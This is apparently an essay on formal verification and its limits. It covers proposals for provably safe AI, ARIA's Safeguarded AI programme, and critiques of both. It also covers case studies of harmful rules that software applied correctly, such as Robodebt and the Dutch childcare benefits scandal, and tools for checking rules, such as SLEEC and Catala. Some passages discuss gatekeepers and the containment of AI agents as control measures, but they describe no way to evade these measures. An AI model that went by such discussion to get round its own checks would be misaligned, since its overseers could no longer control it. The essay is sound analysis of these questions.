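VNN-COMP has a miniature example of such a system, in which a neural network steers a small drone. Researchers also trained a function V that assigns a number to every state of the drone, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V always goes down, the drone settles into steady flight. The tools have to prove roughly this:

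```
for every state x in the region:  V(next state after x) < V(x)
```

Two tools resolved all 80 questions of this kind: the condition held in 68 cases and failed in 12. But they worked out the drone's next state using another small network, which researchers had trained to approximate how the drone flies. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as that network predicts its flight correctly, and checking this takes flight tests.

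A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that building powerful AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control over it. AI would supply the proofs. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to attach a safety proof to each action it recommends, and people would not have to trust the AI because a simple program could check the proof. They expected progress in automated theorem proving, and in understanding the inner workings of neural networks, to make this more and more routine.

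### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both proposals, to which Omohundro replied. Dickson first objected, as Fetzer had in 1988, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example was the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed it, but nobody had a proof that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

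Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary machines, because people can design machines with proofs in mind. His point about physics doesn't help much, because nobody can work out how an aircraft will land from the equations of particle physics. Engineers rely instead on approximations that they have tested by experiment. No unknown physics was involved at Warsaw or in the 737 MAX crashes, either. His point about design is stronger, since seL4's developers wrote their kernel to be provable and the proof about ACAS X needed only simple equations of motion. But engineers can't redesign the viruses, voters and pilots that their machines have to deal with.

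Dickson's second objection was that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should come with proofs that their products are safe. Dickson argued that predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person would require simulating an entire human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

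A defender of the proposals replied that they include much narrower goals, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This goal is far more realistic, because checking a sequence against a list is ordinary programming. But the guarantee is also much weaker, because the machine could still make any dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Dickson also argued that even a perfect model is useless without data about the starting conditions. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain would need a million times as much. A proof doesn't need exact starting values, though, which weakens the objection. The proof about the drone's height sensors covered every pair of readings between 0 and 1. However, the less the engineers know, the larger the range of starting conditions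 they have to cover, and a large enough range will probably include some state in which the system causes harm, so that no proof of safety is possible for that range.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it was superintelligent, by which time it would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. The proofs about xv6 and Signal show that these experts were right.

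The Specula project showed that AI has also become better at modelling, at least for software, than Dickson expected. But Specula's agents could read each system's code and compare its real behaviour with the model. An immune system has no source code, and neither do the people who read a chatbot's answers. Faster proving has therefore done little to resolve Dickson's doubts about world models, which have held up much better than any doubts about proofs.

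Dickson's last objection was that buyers could not tell whether a proof applied to the machine in front of them. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can check the company's proof but can't tell which system is answering. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem either. Dickson thought that only continual inspection of the hardware and software could solve it, and that AI companies would be unlikely to allow that.

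### Proving that the target is secure

During the exchange, Omohundro said he wants to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This goal is easier to defend than proving that an AI behaves well.

An example from one of the critics shows why it is easier to verify the system that could be harmed than the program that might harm it. A database somewhere on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a series of normal requests can trigger. A proof that a program will never harm any other computer would have to account for every bug in every system the program might contact. Proving that the database has no such bug is a far smaller job, and it protects the database from every program that sends it requests.

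Proofs of this kind became much easier to produce in 2026, so Omohundro's narrower goal now looks realistic for a good deal of important software. But that goal leaves out harm that doesn't depend on a security hole, such as an AI persuading an employee to make a payment.

### Hatfield-Dodds's case against

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and says he likes formal verification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues against three ways people hope to use it to make AI safe.

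He considers it hopeless to prove things about a model's weights (its parameters), because even a small language model has a few billion of them. He also thinks a proof that treats them as exact real numbers would be irrelevant, since rounding errors do cause bugs. The 2026 results support him on size, and no tool has come close to handling a model with billions of parameters. He slightly overstates the problem of rounding, because some tools allow for it and a proof with a wide margin may still hold despite small errors.

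He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He is right that the problem moves, but moving it can be useful, because an explicit assumption, such as the pilot's delay in the ACAS X model, is easier to question. Where no one can write a believable model, as with the effects of DNA on people, his approach is clearly better. He thinks proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

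The remaining hope is that AI will write verified software that people can use instead of powerful general AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing such software but doubts that it could replace AI. He argues that ordinary programs can't compete with learned models at what those models do best. Building AI that only gives advice wouldn't be enough either, because somebody would soon put it in a loop that carries out its recommendations. So far he seems to be right. AI agents have produced verified kernels and cryptography, but nobody has produced a verified program that can do what a language model does, and the agents that write the proofs are unverified general-purpose models.

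### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed it and published the plan in early 2024. The plan was to have AI manage things like power grids through a "gatekeeper", a process that would let the AI act only with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade other countries to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

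Much of that plan has since changed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

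Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. There is a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs were about ordinary software and involved no learned model.

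The new plan also covers some of the critics' concerns. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better ways of examining them. She lists showing that a proof is about the system in question, and not another, as an open problem. She also raises a question that no verifier can answer, which is how the people affected should have a say in which risks are acceptable.

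By December 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had not announced a working demonstration of an AI system that controls something physical under a quantitative guarantee. Its public page, *Safeguarded AI*, still describes the demonstrations in the future tense. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but is still developing the system with industrial partners. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from protecting the code on Android devices to containing AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

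Containing an agent is easier than verifying one, because a proof can allow for any output the agent might produce. For example, the proof for the withdrawal program in the first section covers every possible amount, so a language model could choose the amount and the balance would still never go below zero. But an agent with permission to make payments can still pay the wrong person if the account has enough money.

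## Harmful rules that software applied correctly

A program can charge the right person exactly the amount its rule specifies and still do harm because the rule is harmful. The thirty-pound refusal fee in the first section was invented, but governments have used real programs of this kind on hundreds of thousands of people. Inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and England have documented three of them in enough detail to separate the effects of the rule from those of programming errors and the conduct of the officials in charge.

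### A debt of 5,850 dollars

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, calculated people's fortnightly income by averaging what they had earned over a longer period. In a simplified example with invented rates, a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and draws a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights at a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight. Claimants can earn 100 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she received exactly what she was due.

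The program has only her annual income, 26,000 dollars. It divides this by 26 and assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. At that fortnightly income, her benefit would fall by half of 900 dollars, or 450 dollars, leaving 100. The program therefore counts 450 dollars of each payment as an overpayment and bills her for 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

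If E(x) is the benefit due to someone who earns x in a fortnight, the calculation is:

```
E(x) = max(0, 550 − max(0, x − 100) / 2)

average := annual_income / 26
debt := 0
for each fortnight f in which a benefit was paid:
    debt := debt + max(0, paid[f] − E(average))
```

Under the rule, a person's debt is the total of whatever they received above E(average) in each fortnight they drew a benefit. An engineer can prove that the program follows this rule with a loop invariant: after each pass, the debt equals the total for the fortnights processed so far. Both are zero before the first pass, and each pass adds exactly what the rule prescribes for one more fortnight, so they stay equal. When the loop ends, every fortnight has been processed, and the debt is the full amount under the rule. The proof covers every possible income history, including that of the woman who owes nothing.

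### Robodebt

The real scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out its steps. The Department of Human Services compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with income averaged from tax office figures. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If the person failed to show this, it demanded the money back.

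In June 2026, Justice Beach said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully asserted debts against about 433,000 people. The debts came to at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, and the government recovered about 751 million of it.

*Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes one of the people affected, "Mr S", a casual security guard. His pay changed with his shifts, and he said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. When the online system showed him his annual income, he confirmed it because the figure was correct. The system then averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43. He had no payslips, and his employer had gone out of business. The department reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more details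 of his income.

Ordinary mistakes made things worse for some people. An official wrongly decided that "Ms H" had worked for one employer all year. The department then mistakenly told her by letter that she need do nothing more, and eight days later a debt collector demanded $5,874.53. The department eventually reduced her debt to zero too. Better software and training might have prevented those errors. But Mr S's debt involved no malfunction, since the system was designed to average the income of anyone who confirmed an annual figure without giving a breakdown.

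Officials' conduct explains why the rule took effect and lasted so long. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed, according to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing this proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. If everyone had behaved honestly, the rule might never have taken effect, but the dishonesty did not change what the program calculated.

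The Ombudsman's investigation is the closest thing in this case to a verification. Glenn examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. He also noted that the department had not modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, and he suggested that it test a large sample and reconsider who should bear the risk of incomplete information. The department had paused the scheme, but it resumed after his report and ran for more than two years. A formal proof would have supported the same finding with more certainty, but it would not have helped Mr S any more than the investigation did.

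In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and the scheme ended soon after. The government later cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. A 2021 settlement added about $112 million. Documents released by the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement* (2026), about 125,000 people will share $475 million, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total. The second settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. The last payments are due by July 2028.

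Robodebt can also be described as a mistake about the world. If the requirement was to recover only genuine overpayments, the rule met it only under the domain assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time jobs, and especially of students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. On this view, Robodebt resembles the Warsaw accident, in which the braking software met a specification that relied on a false assumption. The Dutch case is harder to describe this way, because the authorities thought the law required the harsh result.

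### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim an allowance that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax office pays it in advance and checks the details later. Suppose a parent's childcare costs 10,000 euros a year and the allowance covers 90% of it, so she receives 9,000 euros and must pay 1,000 herself. Her bank statements show that she paid only 900. The tax office would have demanded all 9,000 euros back. Under a proportionate rule, it would have recognised costs of 9,900 euros, set the allowance at 8,910 and asked her to return 90.

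The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, describes this "all or nothing approach" in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Parents who had acted in good faith had to repay a full year's allowance if they couldn't prove the hours of care or their own contribution. Demands could go back five years, and for some parents one year's allowance was about 30,000 euros. Parliament had included a hardship clause in the law, but it was too narrow to help.

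Tens of thousands of parents suffered. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Here too, factors other than the rule were involved. From 2011, a self-learning algorithm that used citizenship as one of its indicators selected suspicious applications for checking. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's system was discriminatory. The algorithm influenced whom the tax office checked, but the all-or-nothing rule determined how much parents had to repay. Without the algorithm, the tax office would have chosen whom to check more fairly, but it would still have demanded 9,000 euros over a missing 100.

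Officials also acted unlawfully. In one investigation of a childminding agency, they stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because they assumed that 80% of them were "bad". In the end, they found no fraud. From 2012 to 2019, the tax office classed 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, without proper justification in 94% of cases. A correct program could not have prevented this, because people made those judgements.

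Parliament held two inquiries. The first found in 2020 that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The second found that legislation had erased the difference between fraud and a small mistake. Its summary, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), warned that this "could happen again tomorrow".

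The approach ended on 23 October 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law. Parliament widened the hardship clause in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Compensation has been slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to handle at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to get an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of speeding this up, had warned of serious problems with the benefit in a 2017 memo as the tax office's chief legal adviser. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (December 2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about a new ruling that the state is also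 liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary told Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, to keep the spread of grades as similar as possible to previous years'. Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at a school would get each grade, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and adjusted the prediction for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in rank order.

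Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject where a fifth of past students got a B, half got a C and the rest got a D. If this year's students did as well in earlier exams as those past students had, the model awards four Bs, ten Cs and six Ds. The best student gets a B even if she would have got an A in the exam, because no A is available. One could prove that the program always awards the prescribed number of each grade and never gives a student a lower grade than someone ranked beneath them, and her result would satisfy both properties.

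When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because a few past results are a poor basis for a prediction. This favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Four days after the results, following protests, the government and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept such a system.

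Critics objected to England's formula, which the program followed, and the official reviews did not trace the lower grades to a programming error. Ireland also replaced its school-leaving exams with calculated grades that year, but its software malfunctioned. It should have used each student's two best optional subjects in an earlier exam, but it used the two worst. Coding errors gave about 6,100 students at least one grade that was too low, and the education ministry corrected their results. Formal verification would have exposed the subject-selection error because the program departed from a written rule.

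The English rule is harder to condemn than the Australian or the Dutch one. Teachers' grades were generous on the whole, and accepting them raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% to about 38%. That was unfair to people who had taken exams in 2019 and were competing for the same jobs and university places. Ofqual had to choose between keeping grades comparable from year to year and judging each student on their own work. It has since asked schools to keep evidence of students' work in case exams are cancelled again. That evidence would reduce the conflict between the two aims.

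### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal resembles these cases in many ways, but the Horizon software was faulty. Thousands of local post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu, around 1999. It sometimes showed false shortfalls in a branch's accounts. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. It made many of them cover the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon.

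In 2015 a subpostmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze and she pressed Enter several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar cases. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

A specification requiring each transfer to be recorded exactly once would have been uncontroversial, and an attempt to prove that the software met it would have failed because of the fault. Verification might therefore have prevented much of this harm, but it would not have changed how the Post Office treated people once money appeared to be missing. In 2024 Parliament overturned most of the convictions, and in July 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because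 of the scandal.

Horizon also suggests how proofs could do damage. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, which made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves. The government began reconsidering this presumption in 2025. A proof of correctness would be a good reason to trust a program's arithmetic. But if officials could have told Mr S that Centrelink's software was mathematically proved correct, he might have found it even harder to persuade them that he owed nothing.

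### One proof for every rule

The proof about the 5,850 dollars never used the numbers 550 or 100, or the fact that claimants lose half of what they earn above the limit. It used only the fact that the program and the rule contain the same function E. The theorem can therefore be stated for all such functions at once:

```
for every function E and every income history:
    the program that uses E demands exactly what the rule that uses E prescribes
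```

An engineer can make the rule as harsh or as generous as they like without changing a step of the proof. For the woman in the example, four versions of the rule give these results:

| Rule | Her debt | Does the program meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, 100 dollars exempt, half the rest deducted | 5,850 dollars | Yes |
| Average income, nothing exempt, every dollar deducted | 7,150 dollars | Yes |
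| Average income, 1,000 dollars exempt, half the rest deducted | 0 | Yes |
| Actual income in each fortnight, 100 dollars exempt, half the rest deducted | 0 | Yes |

For the last version, the program looks up her income in each fortnight instead of dividing the annual figure by 26, and the argument about the loop stays the same.

A proof that a program correctly applies a rule is not evidence that the rule is harmless, unless programs are more likely to be proved correct when their rules are harmless. Suppose 30% of the rules that a government gives its programmers are harmful, and the programmers can prove their programs correct equally often for harmful and harmless rules. Then 30% of the programs with proofs will apply harmful rules. A proof is still useful to the public because it shows that the program will produce the harm or benefit that is in the rule.

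A rule can cause harm even without a faulty model of the world like the one behind the false alarm about the moon. Even if the Dutch tax office had known exactly what every parent had paid, the all-or-nothing rule would still have taken 9,000 euros from someone who was 100 euros short. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a comparable point in 1977 when he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better at cutting whether someone uses it to help or to hurt.

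### What clerks used to let through

Correct software can increase the harm a rule does, because people who apply rules by hand make mistakes, run out of time and make exceptions. Before Robodebt, the Australian department found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year but had the staff to investigate only about 20,000. With the automated system, it planned about 783,000 reviews in a year. Officials had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom", and usually with the claimant's agreement and other information to support the result, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report in LSJ, an Australian law journal. They could also demand records from employers. The automated scheme left it to claimants to find payslips up to six or seven years old.

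The Dutch law dates from 2005, but the tax office could not check claims on a large scale until it had a new computer system in 2011. Some lower courts decided in favour of parents, but the tax office appealed and the highest administrative court confirmed the harsh interpretation. The lower courts had in effect spared parents by departing from the rule as the higher court read it, which a program that followed the rule would never have done.

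Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in a 2002 study of Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines. Officials there had once judged individual cases, but computers had taken over most decisions, and the people who designed the systems had gained much of the power the officials lost. Bovens and Zouridis also saw advantages, since such a system treats similar cases alike and gives officials less scope for favouritism.

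More discretion does not always mean less harm, since the Dutch officials who assumed that most of a group were cheating were also using discretion. Relying on errors to soften a harsh rule is also unfair to people whose clerks are careful. But a verified program removes the lenient errors along with the harsh ones, so a government that automates a rule should expect the rule's full effect, which it may never have seen before. A rule that looked tolerable when officials applied it to 20,000 people a year, with exceptions, may do unacceptable harm when a computer applies it to 783,000.

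Automation can also expose the harm sooner, because so many people complain at once. The Ombudsman received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, compared with 835 the previous July. Still, Robodebt continued for almost three more years.

### Writing "do no harm" into the specification

Someone would have to define harm, which is difficult, before engineers could add the missing requirement that the program must never harm anyone. With that requirement in the specification, a proof would no longer succeed for a cruel rule.

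*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, formally defines harm for use in autonomous systems. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. The definition handles several examples that had troubled philosophers. But it takes the default as an input, and in a dispute over benefits people often disagree about the default.

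If the Dutch parent who had to repay 9,000 euros should by default repay 90, the demand harms her by 8,910 euros. Parents who see the allowance as theirs might say that she should repay nothing, which would make the harm 9,000 euros. A minister who believes that people have no right to an allowance they can't fully document would set the default at 9,000, and the demand would then do no harm. The same formula gives all three answers, so a proof that the program does no harm would depend on which default the specification's author had chosen, and that choice is itself a norm.

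A blanket ban on making people worse off would not work either. Recovering money from someone who lied to get it leaves that person worse off, yet most people think the state should do it. In England, any limit on the number of top grades disappoints someone, but having no limit devalues the grades of students from other years.

Narrower prohibitions are more promising. The specification could say that no repayment may leave a family with less than a fixed amount to live on, or that a demand may never exceed ten times the undocumented sum. Either clause would have protected many Dutch parents, and an engineer could prove that a program obeys it. The proof would be just as valid with a limit of a thousand times, so this approach also depends on somebody choosing a humane number. Such limits would still be worth setting, because an explicit limit is easier to argue about than the word "harm".

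### A higher law as the specification

Engineers could avoid choosing norms themselves by checking a government program against the law. The rule that officials gave the programmers would then be something to verify, with the statute as the specification. For the simplified Robodebt example, the theorem would be:

```
for every income history:
    debt demanded ≤ total over all fortnights f of max(0, paid[f] − E(income[f]))
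```

The right-hand side uses actual income, as the Australian statute required. The woman's case in the example disproves the theorem, since the program calculates a debt of 5,850 dollars for her and the right-hand side is zero. A model checker or a solver would find a similar case almost immediately.

So this check could have exposed Robodebt. The government's own lawyers had already pointed out most of the problem in 2014, though a counterexample with a name and a sum of money might have been harder to ignore than a legal opinion. The check would also have required an honest description of the program, and the proposal to the Cabinet falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A formal model built from that document would have used actual income, so the theorem would have been true of the model even though it was false of the program.

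The Dutch rule would probably have passed verification. Until 23 October 2019, the country's highest administrative court agreed with the tax office that parents had to repay everything. On 22 October, an engineer who used the court's reading as the specification could have proved that a program demanding all 9,000 euros was correct. The court's judgments the next day would have made the unchanged program incorrect.

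Some lawyers say that the court had misread the law all along. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argues in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the tax office was not legally obliged to demand thousands of euros over a tiny error, and that the courts did not have to approve it. The 2020 inquiry likewise found that the courts had maintained a ruthless approach that went beyond what the law strictly required. The wording of the law gives this view some support, because it required a parent to repay "the entire amount of the recovery" without specifying how large that amount should be when only 100 euros were missing.

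If they are right, a specification based on the statute and the principle of proportionality would have caught the harsh rule years earlier. But somebody would have had to choose that reading over the highest court's, and a government agency would have been very unlikely to let its software engineers do that. A specification taken from the law follows the prevailing interpretation, even if that interpretation is harsh.

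Appealing to the constitution would not have settled the matter in the Netherlands. Dutch courts must apply a statute even if they find it "flagrantly unconstitutional", according to a Venice Commission opinion quoted in NJB's *De Rule of Law in Nederland*. The commission recorded no other Council of Europe member state that excludes constitutional review entirely. Constitutional review could rule out more laws elsewhere, but constitutions also permit many unkind ones. In England, the instruction came from the education secretary, and Ofqual's model largely complied with it.

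In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Checking the scheme against the statute can reveal only the illegality. Officials were told that parliament would have to change the law to allow averaging. If it had, Robodebt would have been legal, and Mr S would have faced the same demand for $3,777.43.

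### Whether stating a rule improves it

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller would have disputed part of this argument. In 1958 he suggested that coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil, because people who have to explain and justify their decisions will generally be drawn towards better ones. By the same reasoning, officials who must write a rule precisely enough for a proof would notice what it does or be ashamed of it. Harmful rules would then be less likely to reach the proof stage, and a successful proof would be some evidence in a rule's favour.

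Robodebt lends this some support. The officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal apparently expected trouble if they mentioned it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems, and listed their effects on fairness separately from their technical aspects. That separation is sensible because an auditor who found no fault in Robodebt's calculations would still have needed to check how they affected casual workers.

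The Dutch case is evidence against Fuller's view. Officials, judges and members of parliament could all see the all-or-nothing approach, and courts gave reasons for it in public, yet it lasted for years. H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's best-known opponent, wrote in 1961 that governing by clear general rules is "compatible with very great iniquity". Fuller's effect also comes from people reading the rule and having to defend it, which they can do before anyone writes a program. An AI agent can translate a harsh rule into a formal specification and prove that a program meets it without any official having to explain the rule to the people it affects.

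## What formal methods can check about a rule

Formal methods can find some faults in a rule itself, if someone first defines what counts as a fault. For example, a solver can show that two rules conflict, or that a lender's program would treat a man and a woman differently. But people have to supply part of that definition, often the part that others would dispute.

### Rules for a care robot

ALMI, a research project, built a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, for instance by bringing them ingredients while they cook pasta. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use it to show how engineers can check rules from ethicists, lawyers and users before a robot has to follow them. They call these SLEEC rules, after the first five adjectives in the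 title. Two of the robot's rules, slightly simplified, are:

```
Fire:  when the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within 2 minutes
Fall:  when the user is on the floor, call for help within 4 minutes,
       unless the user does not agree; then do not call within 4 minutes
```

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. If the robot calls at time t, the fire rule requires 1 ≤ t ≤ 3 and the fall rule requires t > 4. No value of t satisfies both, so the robot must break one rule. The solver translates the rules into constraints like these and searches for a situation in which the robot cannot satisfy them all.

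A solver can also find other faults, such as redundant rules. Suppose the robot must already call within two minutes of an alarm, and a fire officer adds a rule that it must call within five. The solver searches for a run in which the robot breaks the new rule but follows all the others. It finds none, because a call within two minutes is also within five, so the new rule is redundant.

To find a gap in the rules, someone has to name an outcome to avoid, such as a user lying on the floor for an hour without help. The solver then finds a run in which this happens although the robot breaks no rule. In this run, the user refuses help, the robot makes no call for four minutes, and after that no rule requires it to do anything.

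Rules can also forbid too much. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the fall rule stops the robot from calling for help in the first four minutes, when the call is most urgent. The solver can detect this only if somebody has listed "get help for an unconscious user" as something the robot must be able to do.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the fall rule by applying the ban on calling only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers. They also shorten the ban from four minutes to one, which removes the conflict with the fire rule. But the shorter ban lets the robot override a conscious user's refusal after a minute even when there is no fire. The engineers could have kept the four-minute ban and made an exception for fires. Both versions are consistent, and choosing between them means deciding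 how much a person's refusal should count.

Experts have tried these checks on a moderate scale. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports nine case studies, one of them on a drone that detects tree diseases. People including ethicists, lawyers and engineers worked with 233 rules and found 62 problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of rules but only 40 problems. In that study, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer also tried an improved version of the tool. It helped them resolve conflicts faster but was less useful for gaps. When it listed more than four existing rules that might be relevant, using the list was little better than reading all the rules.

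Two papers from 2026 take the method further. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a health monitor that is tracking a patient outdoors when the patient withdraws consent to tracking. The solver found that this conflicts with another rule, which requires the system to continue. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* covers systems that apply SLEEC rules as they run. If several exceptions to a rule hold at once, the last one listed takes precedence, so whoever orders the exceptions also ranks the values behind them.

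A robot whose only rule is "never call for help" would pass a check for conflicting rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which shows how to run such rules through standard solvers, therefore calls an ethical review of the entire system "essential".

### Tax law and its exceptions

Legislatures usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes several pages later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language that follows this order, so that lawyers can compare each piece of code with the paragraph beside it. One of their examples is a US tax provision. People who sell their home can leave up to $250,000 of the profit out of their taxable income, and a later paragraph raises the limit for some married couples. In simplified form:

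```
paragraph (b)(1):      limit = $250,000
paragraph (b)(2)(A):   exception: limit = $500,000 if the couple qualifies
```

The word "exception" gives the second line priority. Without it, both lines would apply to a qualifying couple, and the program would stop with an error. A contradiction in the law, or in someone's reading of it, therefore can't silently produce an arbitrary answer. But people find the contradiction only when they run the program on a case where both lines apply.

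Merigoux and colleagues proved that a central step in translating Catala programs into ordinary code preserves their meaning. The proof took 3,500 lines and one person-month, and while writing it they discovered that their first version of the theorem was false. Lawyers still have to check by reading that a Catala program matches the statute, because the proof does not cover this. In a small study, 18 law students with no programming experience read some Catala code in which the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison. After a question session, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

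The researchers also wrote a program for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code and on executive orders. Its results matched those of the government's online simulator. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, which belongs to a project called OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca corrected the mistake. Writing the law out formally had forced the researchers to deal with every article, and this exposed the mistake without a proof.

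Tools can now do some of this searching. *CUTECat* (2024) automatically generates test cases for Catala programs. In the French housing benefit rules, it found a conflict that affects people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found it by hand. A tool can list such cases, but somebody with legal authority has to decide which rule applies.

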